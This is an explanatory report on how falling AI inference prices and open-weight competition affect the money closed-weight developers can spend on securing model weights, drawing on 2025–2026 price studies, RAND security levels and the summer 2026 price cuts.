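# Falling AI inference prices and the money available for securing model weights in serving

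## What serving a model costs, and why secrecy is part of the bill

A trained large language model consists mainly of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions of them in the biggest models and sometimes a few trillion. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Running it to answer users' requests is called inference, or serving. Most customers of the strongest models never hold the weights. They send text to a company's data centre, get text back and pay by the token, a short piece of text that may be a whole word or part of one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research nonprofit RAND, gives an average of about four tokens for every three words.

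Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access to these closed-weight models, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others publish the weights, as DeepSeek in China and Meta with its Llama family have done, and any company with suitable hardware may then serve these open-weight models and charge for access. Sellers of closed-weight and open-weight models compete for many of the same customers, but only the closed-weight sellers have to spend money keeping weights secret. In the long run, that money has to come from what customers pay for tokens, which raises the worry that a steep fall in token prices could leave too little to protect the weights.

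Theft matters because the weights hold nearly everything a developer has paid for. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. If someone then uses it for a cyberattack or to help make a weapon, much of the damage falls on people other than the developer.

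### One request, from prompt to answer

*Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a paper on planning serving capacity, describes how a serving system handles a request, such as a question typed into a chat application. The system first checks whether to admit the request. A router then adds it to the queue of one of several running instances of the model, perhaps the least busy one or one that has already processed the same opening text. When the request's turn comes, the instance processes the whole prompt in parallel, which is called prefill. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decode.

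A model's weights have to be in the memory of the machines that answer requests. During decode, the stage that generates the answer, the machine runs the full model once for each new token, and on each run the graphics processor (GPU) reads the weights layer by layer from its own high-speed memory (*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, 2026). An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes roughly 500 passes through the weights. A frontier model's weights can run to terabytes, and no seller could fetch that much data from secure remote storage for every pass.

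Reading the weights from memory also affects the cost. A server handles many users' requests together as a batch, and one reading of the weights serves them all. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to "one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders". Larger batches spread the cost of each reading over more requests, so a seller with plenty of traffic can serve a token more cheaply than one whose machines are half idle. But each conversation needs its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the machine rereads at every step. The cache grows with the length of the text, and because memory is finite, it limits how many requests fit in a batch.

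A company can encrypt model weights on disk and on the network, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) states that the computation itself needs full access to the weights, inputs and outputs. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, would solve this problem if it were fast enough. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private model serving, reports that one such system, THOR, generates about 0.2 tokens per second.

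Developers also have to guard many machines. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 server nodes with eight GPUs each to serve its V3 and R1 models in early 2025, according to The Decoder, and each node must have held all or part of a model. Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate pools of machines, which puts the weights in both. Other companies may own the machines. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements under which Anthropic draws computing capacity from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. A closed-weight developer that uses other companies' machines has to consider the security risk from their staff as well as its own.

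### Price, cost and margin

Let *p* be the price of a million tokens and *c* the direct cost of serving them, chiefly the hire or upkeep of the machines and their power. The serving margin is the share of revenue left over:

serving margin = (*p* − *c*) / *p*

DeepSeek's figures are dated but still make a useful example. Its fleet of 226.75 nodes, or 1,814 GPUs, cost $87,072 a day at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour. The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* compares this with a theoretical daily revenue of $562,027. The 545% is profit divided by cost. Dividing the same profit by revenue, as in the formula above, gives a serving margin of about 84.5%. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower, so the true margin was also lower.

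The example also shows where *c* comes from. A node cost $16 an hour and could generate 14,800 tokens a second, so output cost about 30 cents per million tokens at full capacity. The node could process input about five times as fast, for about 6 cents per million tokens.

Before a company makes a profit, its serving margin has to cover salaries, research, the next training run and most of its security spending. Some security costs grow with use. If protected hardware slows each request down, for example, the company needs more machines for the same traffic. Fixed costs, such as a security team, a guarded building or an outside group hired to attempt a break-in, stay the same however many tokens the company sells. Other costs fall between the two. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs in question, says that attestation, a signed report from the hardware that proves which software is running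 on it, typically happens once, when a machine starts up. Other costs of NVIDIA's protected mode recur while the model is running.

Write *s* for the running cost of security per million tokens, *F* for the fixed cost per year, and *N* for the number of millions of tokens sold in a year. What remains from each million tokens is then

*p* − *c* − *s* − *F*/*N*

In a hypothetical example, a seller charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 serving them, which leaves $6, a margin of 60%. Protected hardware adds 5% to the serving cost, or 20 cents per million tokens. The seller also spends $10 million a year on fixed security and sells ten trillion tokens a year, which adds another $1 per million. Security therefore takes $1.20, a fifth of the $6. If rivals force the price down to $5 while the serving cost stays at $4, the margin falls to 20%, and the $1 left is not enough to cover the $1.20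 for security.

If the serving cost had halved along with the price, the margin would have stayed at 60%. The running cost of security, at 5% of the serving cost, would also have halved, from 20 cents to 10. The fixed cost would have stayed the same, so the company would have had to sell twice as many tokens to keep it at the same share of revenue. The effect of a price fall on a security budget therefore depends on how costs and volumes change with it.

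### Two kinds of confidentiality

"Secure inference" can mean weight confidentiality or user-data confidentiality. Weight confidentiality prevents anyone, including outsiders, employees and the owner of the machines, from copying the weights. User-data confidentiality prevents others, including the company that serves the model, from reading a customer's prompts and the model's answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the two as independent, so a system may provide either or both, and each needs its own design.

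Some hosts of open-weight models sell confidentiality for user data alone. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* offers models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, among others, and lets customers check each response against an attestation report. According to Tinfoil's *Platform Overview*, an ordinary host decrypts a customer's text before the model processes it, and only a contract stops the host from reading or keeping it. Tinfoil calls this "pinky-promise security". Its own service uses confidential computing, in which the text stays encrypted until it reaches the GPU and is processed in hardware-protected memory that the operator cannot read. *OpenPcc* describes a similar prototype that runs a small Llama model. The prototype is designed for the case where the attacker is the cloud provider or the service's own administrator, and it wipes the prompt and the key-value cache before the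 answer leaves the machine.

None of this equipment guards a secret model, because anyone can download the Llama weights. RAND says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. The host's security spending protects only its customers' data.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it brought in more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access to them. The least conventional control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. This limit works because the weights are very large and the model's answers are small. At about four characters to a token, a node writing 14,800 tokens a second sends out roughly 60 kilobytes of text a second, and a thief restricted to that rate would need more than six months to remove one terabyte. Anthropic's actual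 limits were looser. It called them preliminary and expected to tighten them until it was very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

A customer of Claude would not have noticed the change, since the answers were no better and no more private than before. This affects who pays, because a hospital or a bank may well pay extra to keep its prompts private, but that money need not go toward protecting the weights. The same hardware can do both, since an operator can withhold the model's decryption key until the machine has passed attestation, but someone has to decide to use it that way.

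### How much protection

Most discussions of weight security now use RAND's scale, which defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | A measure that enters at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication |
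| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Storage of weights on servers only, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing for weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage of weights on a completely isolated network |

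Cost and effort rise steeply towards the bottom of the table. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Since then, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have begun to turn that level into a standard for AI data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), and RAND concludes in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) that companies could build SL5 facilities for serving models today with proven technology. But limited connectivity and fixed software would make these facilities awkward for general use, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A mass-market chat service would be harder to run at SL5 because it has to stay online for everybody.

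### The argument in five premises

The case that falling prices endanger weight security runs as follows.

1. The price of a given level of model capability falls fast.
2. Competition, above all from hosts of open-weight models, stops sellers from keeping the savings when serving gets cheaper.
3. Security costs are large relative to the margin that remains.
4. Firms with thin margins buy less security.
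5. Neither customers nor regulators make up the gap.

A company therefore cannot be relied on to protect its weights well voluntarily. If it pays for strong security while its rivals do not, it must charge more or earn less, and eventually it will cut back. Only a requirement that binds all competitors equally would sustain strong security.

The premises depend on one another. Falling prices do little harm to a seller whose costs fall just as quickly, so the first premise needs the second. A thin margin could still pay for security if security were cheap, so the argument also needs the third. The fourth is about how managers behave, which arithmetic alone cannot establish. A company with little to spare might still guard its weights closely, since they are what it sells. The fifth rules out other sources of money and pressure. It has some initial plausibility because the harm from stolen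 weights can fall on strangers, whose safety a buyer of tokens has little reason to pay for.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, warn that competing developers may see security as a costly constraint and may hold back from investing in it if they believe their peers are doing the same. They also give the opposing view, that commercial interest and reputation already push developers to protect their intellectual property.

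Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry for some of the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally because of a "collective action problem". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that the earlier policy had presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

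In both documents, the pressure on security comes from the race to build more capable models, because security work takes time. If the argument from falling prices is right, there is also pressure through the revenue from models already on sale, which would persist even if the race slowed down.

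## How fast inference prices are falling

Published estimates of how fast AI inference prices are falling range from about 7% to more than 99% a year. Much of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. The lowest tracks what sellers charge for models already on sale, while the highest track the cheapest way to reach a fixed test score. Neither approach measures sellers' revenue per token.

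### Four prices for one service

The posted price is the easiest to look up. Sellers usually list one price for input tokens, a higher one for output tokens and a much lower one for cached input, which is text the system has already processed and kept. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 at $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens and 50 cents per million cached tokens (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*).

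Once a model is on sale, its posted price seldom changes. Of 421 paid models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies, 76% kept the same price from 22 August to 19 November 2026 (overfeed.news, *OpenRouter price changes*, 2026). Only 6% of closed-weight models changed price in that period. Large cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July, are unusual.

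The effective price is total spending divided by total tokens, so it depends on the mix of tokens buyers use as well as on list prices. Someone chatting with Opus 5 who uses three input tokens for every output token, with nothing cached, pays an average of $10 per million tokens. A coding agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly to finish a task, rereads its earlier work at every step. If 90% of its tokens are cached input, 9% new input and 1% output, the average is $1.15 per million, almost 90% less for the same model at the same list prices. The seller does less work for a cached token, so its margin may be no lower.

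A quality-adjusted price holds capability constant. If a company replaces a $10 model with a much better $10 model, the posted price has not changed, but a given level of capability has become cheaper.

The price of a completed task is the price per token times the number of tokens the task takes, and these two factors can move in opposite directions. In October 2026 the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). In early November agents paid 12 cents per million tokens and people paid 41 cents. At those rates an agent's request cost about one cent, roughly seven times as much as a person's, despite the lower price per token.

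### The cheapest way to reach a given score

Several researchers have fixed a test score and tracked the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. The research group Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. By December 2024, a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, scored 53% at 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI estimated from a series of such points that the price of matching GPT-4's score on this exam fell 40-fold a year. Its estimates for other scores and benchmarks ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The steepest falls were all from the most recent year, and the group was unsure that they would last.

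In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) cites two estimates from the same period that are near or below the bottom of that range. In 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that prices were falling about tenfold a year, which became a common rule of thumb. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found a five- to tenfold annual fall for a given level of benchmark performance.

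In September 2026 Epoch AI revisited the question with a better measure, the cost of answering a question, which accounts for both the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each token. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025 an OpenAI model in the o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost per question fell more slowly on game puzzles, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster on mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold.

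The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and two years later it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology remove it. If so, a developer with the best model on the market has a few months to earn that premium.

These rates apply to a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever one appears, which few buyers do. They also rest on the assumption that models with the same score are equally useful. A small model can do well on a well-known benchmark and still be worse than an older, larger model at ordinary work. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

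### Prices across the whole market

Broader studies find slower falls. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 prices of well-known models from 2020 to 2026 and sorts them into economy models (below 50 cents per million input tokens), mid-tier models (up to $5) and flagships (above $5). Du fitted an exponential decline to each group. In the fitted curves, prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models, every 1.55 years for mid-tier models and every 3.59 years for flagships.

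The curves fit poorly, explaining 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in the mid tier and only 3% among flagships. The flagship half-life therefore means very little. Du's explanation is that the large premium developers charged for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept pushing flagship prices back up. Defining the tiers by price also weakens the method, because a flagship that becomes cheap enough stops counting as a flagship and its price decline is left out of the flagship trend. Du illustrates the mid-tier decline with a path that starts from GPT-4 at $30, which the paper's own definition places among the flagships.

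Zhu's study is the most careful of the group. It draws on about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and uses benchmark scores to place 500 models on a single scale of capability. Zhu used these data to build two kinds of index for January 2025 to July 2026.

A matched-model index follows each model's own posted price from month to month. It fell by 0.07 log points a year, or about 7%. A hedonic index, the other kind, uses a regression to separate price from quality:

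log *p* = *α* + *βθ* + *δ*

Here *p* is a model's posted price in a given month, *θ* is its capability, and *α* is a constant. The coefficient *β* is the amount that one more unit of capability adds to the log price. The last term, *δ*, varies by month and gives the price level with capability held constant, so its change over time is the change in the average log price minus *β* times the change in average capability. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 log points a year, while their capability rose by an amount worth 0.58 log points a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 log points a year, a fall of about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

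Buyers got more for their money because better models arrived at roughly the old prices. Two months account for half of the index's fall: February 2025, when new models included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and September 2025, when they included GPT-5 mini and nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though the interval for those months is wide.

The 40% figure is also sensitive to method. Zhu found signs that developers may have trained models on six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. The rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 log points a year, or 29% to 59%, depending on whether those six are included and which of three methods is used to handle measurement error. The index also weights all models equally, regardless of how much they are used. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, weighting by use steepened the fall from 1.94 to 3.07 log points a year.

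The first version of the paper gave 0.73 instead of 0.51, over a period that ran through August 2026. Zhu took the August prices from live web pages and the earlier prices from archived ones. The live pages listed many models that the archived pages had missed, and this change of source looked like a fall in price. Models with a price in both July and August showed a median change of zero.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it was rising or falling. The token counts came from one measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's dataset. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 13-fold figure.

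The studies report their results in different units, all of which convert to a percentage fall per year. An *n*-fold fall is 1 − 1/*n*, a half-life of *h* years is 1 − 2^(−1/*h*), and a fall of *g* log points is 1 − e^(−*g*).

| What the researchers tracked | Reported rate | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at a fixed score, Epoch AI in 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold a year | 89% to 99.9% |
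| Cost per question at a fixed score, Roodman and Bye | 13-fold a year | 92% |
| Equivalent performance, Appenzeller | 10-fold a year | 90% |
| Given benchmark performance, Gundlach and colleagues | 5-fold to 10-fold a year | 80% to 90% |
| Economy models, Du | half-life of 1.10 years | 47% |
| Mid-tier models, Du | half-life of 1.55 years | 36% |
| Posted prices at constant capability, Zhu | 0.51 log points a year | 40% |
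| Posted prices of the same models over time, Zhu | 0.07 log points a year | 7% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The earlier studies end before or soon after Zhu's data begin. Whether a study tracks the cheapest model or the whole market also matters, but it does not explain all of the remaining difference. When Zhu tracked only the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, that price fell 37% a year for the upper half of the scale and 57% for the top quarter.

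The argument's first premise still stands. Every study that holds capability constant finds that prices are falling, and the central estimate of 40% a year would be fast in almost any other industry. But a fall of 92% a year creates much more pressure than one of 40%. After two years, a level of capability that initially cost $10 would cost $3.60 at the slower rate and about six cents at the faster one.

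### What buyers paid in 2026

Posted prices leave out discounts, caching and buyers' choices among models. Three sources track effective prices, which fell steeply in all three during 2026.

Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, calculates the average price per million tokens that American businesses on its platform pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that this price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. In October, Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that the same index had fallen 48% from a peak of $1.22 in late February. The two peaks differ, and Ramp may have revised its series between the reports. In November, Kharazian (2026) wrote in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average had dropped another 21% in a month.

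Phillips also reports that an index from the data firm Silicon Data, which weights prices by the volume of tokens sold, fell from $2.07 in late May to under $1 in October. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November, while the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold.

These falls are much steeper than any in the posted prices, and a change in what people buy can produce them even if posted prices stay the same. For example, if a seller charges $10 per million tokens for a strong model and $1 for a small one, buyers who switch to the small one pay less per token although neither posted price has changed.

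| | Strong model | Small model | Revenue | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 million tokens | 50 million tokens | $550 | $5.50 |
| Customers add new work on the small model | 50 million | 450 million | $950 | $1.90 |
| Customers move existing work to the small model | 10 million | 90 million | $190 | $1.90 |

The average price falls by 65% whether customers bring new work to the cheaper model or move old work to it, although the seller has changed neither price. An index of effective prices would show the same fall in both cases, but revenue rises by 73% in the first and falls by 65% in the second.

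Both things seem to have happened in 2026. The price of people's own use of OpenRouter fell from 82 cents per million tokens in early January to 41 cents in early November. For agents, the price fell from $1.00 to 12 cents, and their share of all tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November. Input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October, and an output token cost on average 28 times as much as a cached input token, so much of the new volume was the cheapest kind of token. Open-weight models also took a much larger share of tokens over the year.

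Existing work also appears to be moving to cheaper models. Businesses told Ramp they were setting cheaper models as the company-wide default, and the most advanced models' share of tokens on Ramp's platform fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. OpenAI and Anthropic also cut their prices, so the shift to cheaper models does not explain the whole fall in prices.

The mix effect is clearest in November. On OpenRouter, 83% of 374 paid models kept the same posted price all month, and the rest had 129 cuts and 123 rises between them (overfeed.news, *OpenRouter in November 2026*, 2026). Paid tokens grew by 39% in the latest four-week comparison, to mid-November, while spending stayed flat (EconoTimes, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell*, 2026). That implies the average price fell by about 28% in roughly a month, while posted prices barely changed.

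### The price that pays for security

Over a whole year, the earlier formula for what a seller has left becomes *N*(*p* − *c* − *s*) − *F*, where *p* is the effective price, not the quality-adjusted price. A developer that keeps releasing better models can hold its posted prices steady while the quality-adjusted price falls 40% a year. The quality-adjusted price still matters indirectly, because a developer that stopped improving its models would soon be selling an old one while competitors sold better ones at the same price. To keep up, a developer has to pay for new training runs out of the same margin.

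A company's ability to afford the fixed part of a security budget depends on its total revenue, not just its effective price, as the two-model seller shows. If a company's sales had followed OpenRouter's totals, a fixed cost equal to 10% of its revenue in January would have fallen to about 1.2% in late November, even though its average price fell by 84%. This example is generous because OpenRouter's growth includes new customers who may have bought their tokens elsewhere before. Still, for most of 2026, volume grew fast enough to make fixed security costs easier to cover.

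By the autumn, usage was growing only slightly faster than prices were falling. EconoTimes reports that a measure of price elasticity on OpenRouter, roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%, fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Spending rises as prices fall if elasticity is above 1, but at 1.2 it barely rises. Kharazian reports that token spending on Ramp's platform grew in October by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, and that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two companies' revenue from Ramp customers. Those heavy users also have the most to gain from sending routine work to a cheaper model. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) uses the term "AI dollars" to make the point that investors care about what customers spend, and that usage can surge while spending slows.

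When prices fall and customers' total spending stays flat, costs that grow with use are harder to cover than fixed costs. The hypothetical seller described earlier sells ten trillion tokens a year at $10 per million. It spends $4.20 per million on serving and the running cost of security, plus $10 million a year on fixed security costs, which leaves $48 million of its $100 million revenue for everything else. If its customers use 39% more tokens for the same $100 million, and its cost per token does not change, it has less than $32 million left. To get back to $48 million, it would have to cut its cost per token by 28%, the same percentage as the price fell. Cached tokens would provide some of that saving because they take less computing. The seller would not have got the rest from cheaper machines in 2026, since Phillips reports that GPU rental prices rose over the year.

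## How open-weight competition affects the margins of closed-model companies

The argument's second premise is that competition, above all from hosts of open-weight models, forces companies to lower their prices when they find cheaper ways to serve their models, rather than keep the saving. If so, a closed-model company's margin depends less on its efficiency gains than on how much better its models are than open-weight ones.

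### How published weights cap a price

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can download them, rent GPUs and start selling tokens. The host has no training costs to recover, because the developer paid them, and no need to keep the weights secret. Customers have little reason to stay with one host, since all of them run the same model. Suppose serving a million tokens costs a well-run host $1, and the first host charges $3. A second can win customers by charging $2.50 and a third by charging $2, until competition brings the price down to just above $1. On OpenRouter, where several hosts often compete to serve the same model, the number of hosts rose from 78 to 131 in 2026.

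Some new hosts cannot match the going price. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. A host needs many GPUs to hold a model of that size, and it needs heavy traffic to fill its batches. The busiest hosts therefore have lower costs than a new host, and the price settles near those lower costs.

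The developer of an open-weight model faces the same price. DeepSeek sells access to its own models, but it cannot charge much more than outside hosts do for identical answers, so it may struggle to recover its training costs from token sales. Some developers release their weights anyway. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. Meta makes no money directly from the model (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*). The supply of free models depends on such companies having other reasons to keep paying for training.

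A closed-weight seller has to persuade buyers to pay more than the open-weight price. Call that price *h*, and let *v* be the most a buyer would add to it, per million tokens, for the closed model's better answers or service. The buyer chooses the closed model only if *p* ≤ *h* + *v*. Subtracting the seller's serving cost *c* from both sides gives

*p* − *c* ≤ *v* + (*h* − *c*)

On each million tokens, a closed seller can therefore keep at most its lead, *v*, plus any amount by which its serving cost is below the open-weight price. That sum has to pay for research, training and security. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so the comparison works only if *h* and *p* refer to the same amount of work.

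In a hypothetical case, the open-weight price is $1.10, the closed seller's serving cost is $1, and the buyer values the closed model's lead over the open-weight model at $2. The seller can charge up to $3.10 and keep $2.10, a margin of 68%. If a new open-weight model halves the lead, the seller can charge at most $2.10, and the margin falls to 52%. If instead a technical advance halves the open-weight price and the serving cost while the lead stays worth $2, the seller can charge $2.55 and keep $2.05, a margin of 80%. A shrinking lead therefore harms the closed seller much more than cheaper serving does by itself.

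Some buyers value the closed models' lead more than others. A law firm checking a merger agreement may pay many times the open-weight price for a slightly lower risk of error, while a retailer sorting millions of customer emails may pay almost nothing extra. Closed sellers therefore offer a range of models, and the cap should constrain the cheapest ones most. They also charge for better service. For example, OpenAI sells a fast mode of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. But companies that host open-weight models can compete on service too. Sacra reports that the American host Fireworks offers Kimi K3 on US-only servers and retains none of the customer's data.

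Patience argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning much of the market, because buyers who could switch have bargaining power even if they stay. Switching is easy for many developers. Woolf notes that trying another model can mean changing just one setting in a coding tool. Whether closed sellers' prices move towards the open-weight price is therefore a better test of this pressure than the market share of open-weight models.

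### The price cuts of summer 2026

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 family on 26 June 2026, with Sol as the flagship, Terra in the middle and Luna as the small, cheap model. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), posted on 29 July, advertised Luna at 80% less than Sol. The next day, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI cut Luna's price by another 80%, which made it 96% cheaper than Sol. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) names cheaper Chinese open-weight models as a source of pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

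In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI instead described the cut as a way to pass efficiency gains on to customers. It had used Sol, under human direction, to rewrite the low-level software that runs on the GPUs, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Separate experiments raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

A 20% saving cannot by itself pay for an 80% price cut. If the price falls by a fraction *a* and the unit cost by a fraction *b*, a serving margin of *m* becomes

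1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, this is 1 − 4(1 − *m*). A seller that began with a 90% margin would be left with 60%, and one that began with 75% would have no margin left. However, the 20% figure applies to Sol, and OpenAI also credited the lower prices to years of improvements in how it builds and serves models. Luna's costs may have fallen by more than that, or its launch price may have included a very wide margin. In either case, OpenAI cut a price it had set a few weeks earlier.

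When OpenAI cut Luna's price, it published a chart of models' cost per task against their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark. 江 (2026), in *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售*, reports that Luna scored above 50 at about five cents a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, cost less than most frontier models but scored about 44. Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored close to Luna but cost more. At its old price Luna would have cost about 25 cents a task, and Woolf judges that it would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is a judgement about value for money. Luna would still have scored higher, so a buyer who needed the extra points might have disagreed.

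More cuts followed. The table applies the prices in Woolf's timeline to the token mix of the coding agent described earlier, which is 90% cached input, 9% new input and 1% output. All prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model and date of price | Input | Output | Cached input | Average for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.0028 | 0.018 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 26 June | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
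| GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 July | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 21 August | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
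| Claude Fable 5, June | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 | 1.63 |

In June, running the agent on Luna would have cost about 13 times as much as running it on DeepSeek's small open-weight model, V4 Flash. By late September, Luna's successor would have cost about 1.3 times as much as V4 Flash. This is close to what the theory predicts for a cheap model that does routine work. The comparison uses DeepSeek's launch price and ignores differences in quality and in the number of tokens each model needs, but those differences would have to be large to explain a tenfold fall in the price ratio in three months.

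The cut also won business. Sacra reports that Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens in the week ending 18 August, while Opus 5 ranked ninth. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI again credited improvements in inference and caching when it halved Luna's prices in September.

The price of a small model like DeepSeek V4 Flash is unlikely to have determined what Anthropic charges for its more expensive models, since the agent would have paid over 40 times as much for Opus 5.5. The timing of the price cuts suggests rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic made the introductory price of its mid-range Sonnet 5 permanent on 10 August, and OpenAI cut Sol's price 11 days later. On 1 September Anthropic cut the price of cached input for its most expensive model by 75%. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 both came out on 22 September, each cheaper than the model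 it replaced. A week later OpenAI halved the price of Sol's cached input to 5% of the input price, the same proportion as Anthropic's. Woolf calls the sequence tit-for-tat but doubts that the rivalry explains a cut as deep as 80%.

Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needed less computing than Opus 5 and that the price reflected this. The company did not disclose how much less, so outsiders cannot tell whether its margin on the model rose or fell.

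### How tightly the cap binds

Usage on OpenRouter is the best evidence for a tight cap. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens there in the first week of December 2025, 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. Buyers had been much less willing to switch a year earlier. According to MIT Sloan, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models had nearly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens even though open models reached about 90% of their performance on release and cost 87% less to run.

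Closed models nevertheless kept nearly three-quarters of the spending on OpenRouter in 2026. If that share holds for the week when they had 27% of the tokens, an average closed-model token cost about eight times as much as an average open-model token. The 87% discount that Nagle and Yue found implies almost the same ratio. Open-weight models thus took most of the tokens without closing the gap in average price, probably because the buyers who left were those who valued closed models' lead least. Buyers were still willing to pay a large premium for the work they kept on closed models.

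Spending by ordinary companies makes the cap look looser still. Ramp tracks which of its business customers pay for platforms that offer open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that the share of AI-buying businesses paying for these platforms rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. It later reached 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp. Ramp considers even this an overestimate of open-weight use because the same platforms also sell closed models. It concludes that open-weight adoption did not drive the trends in its spending data.

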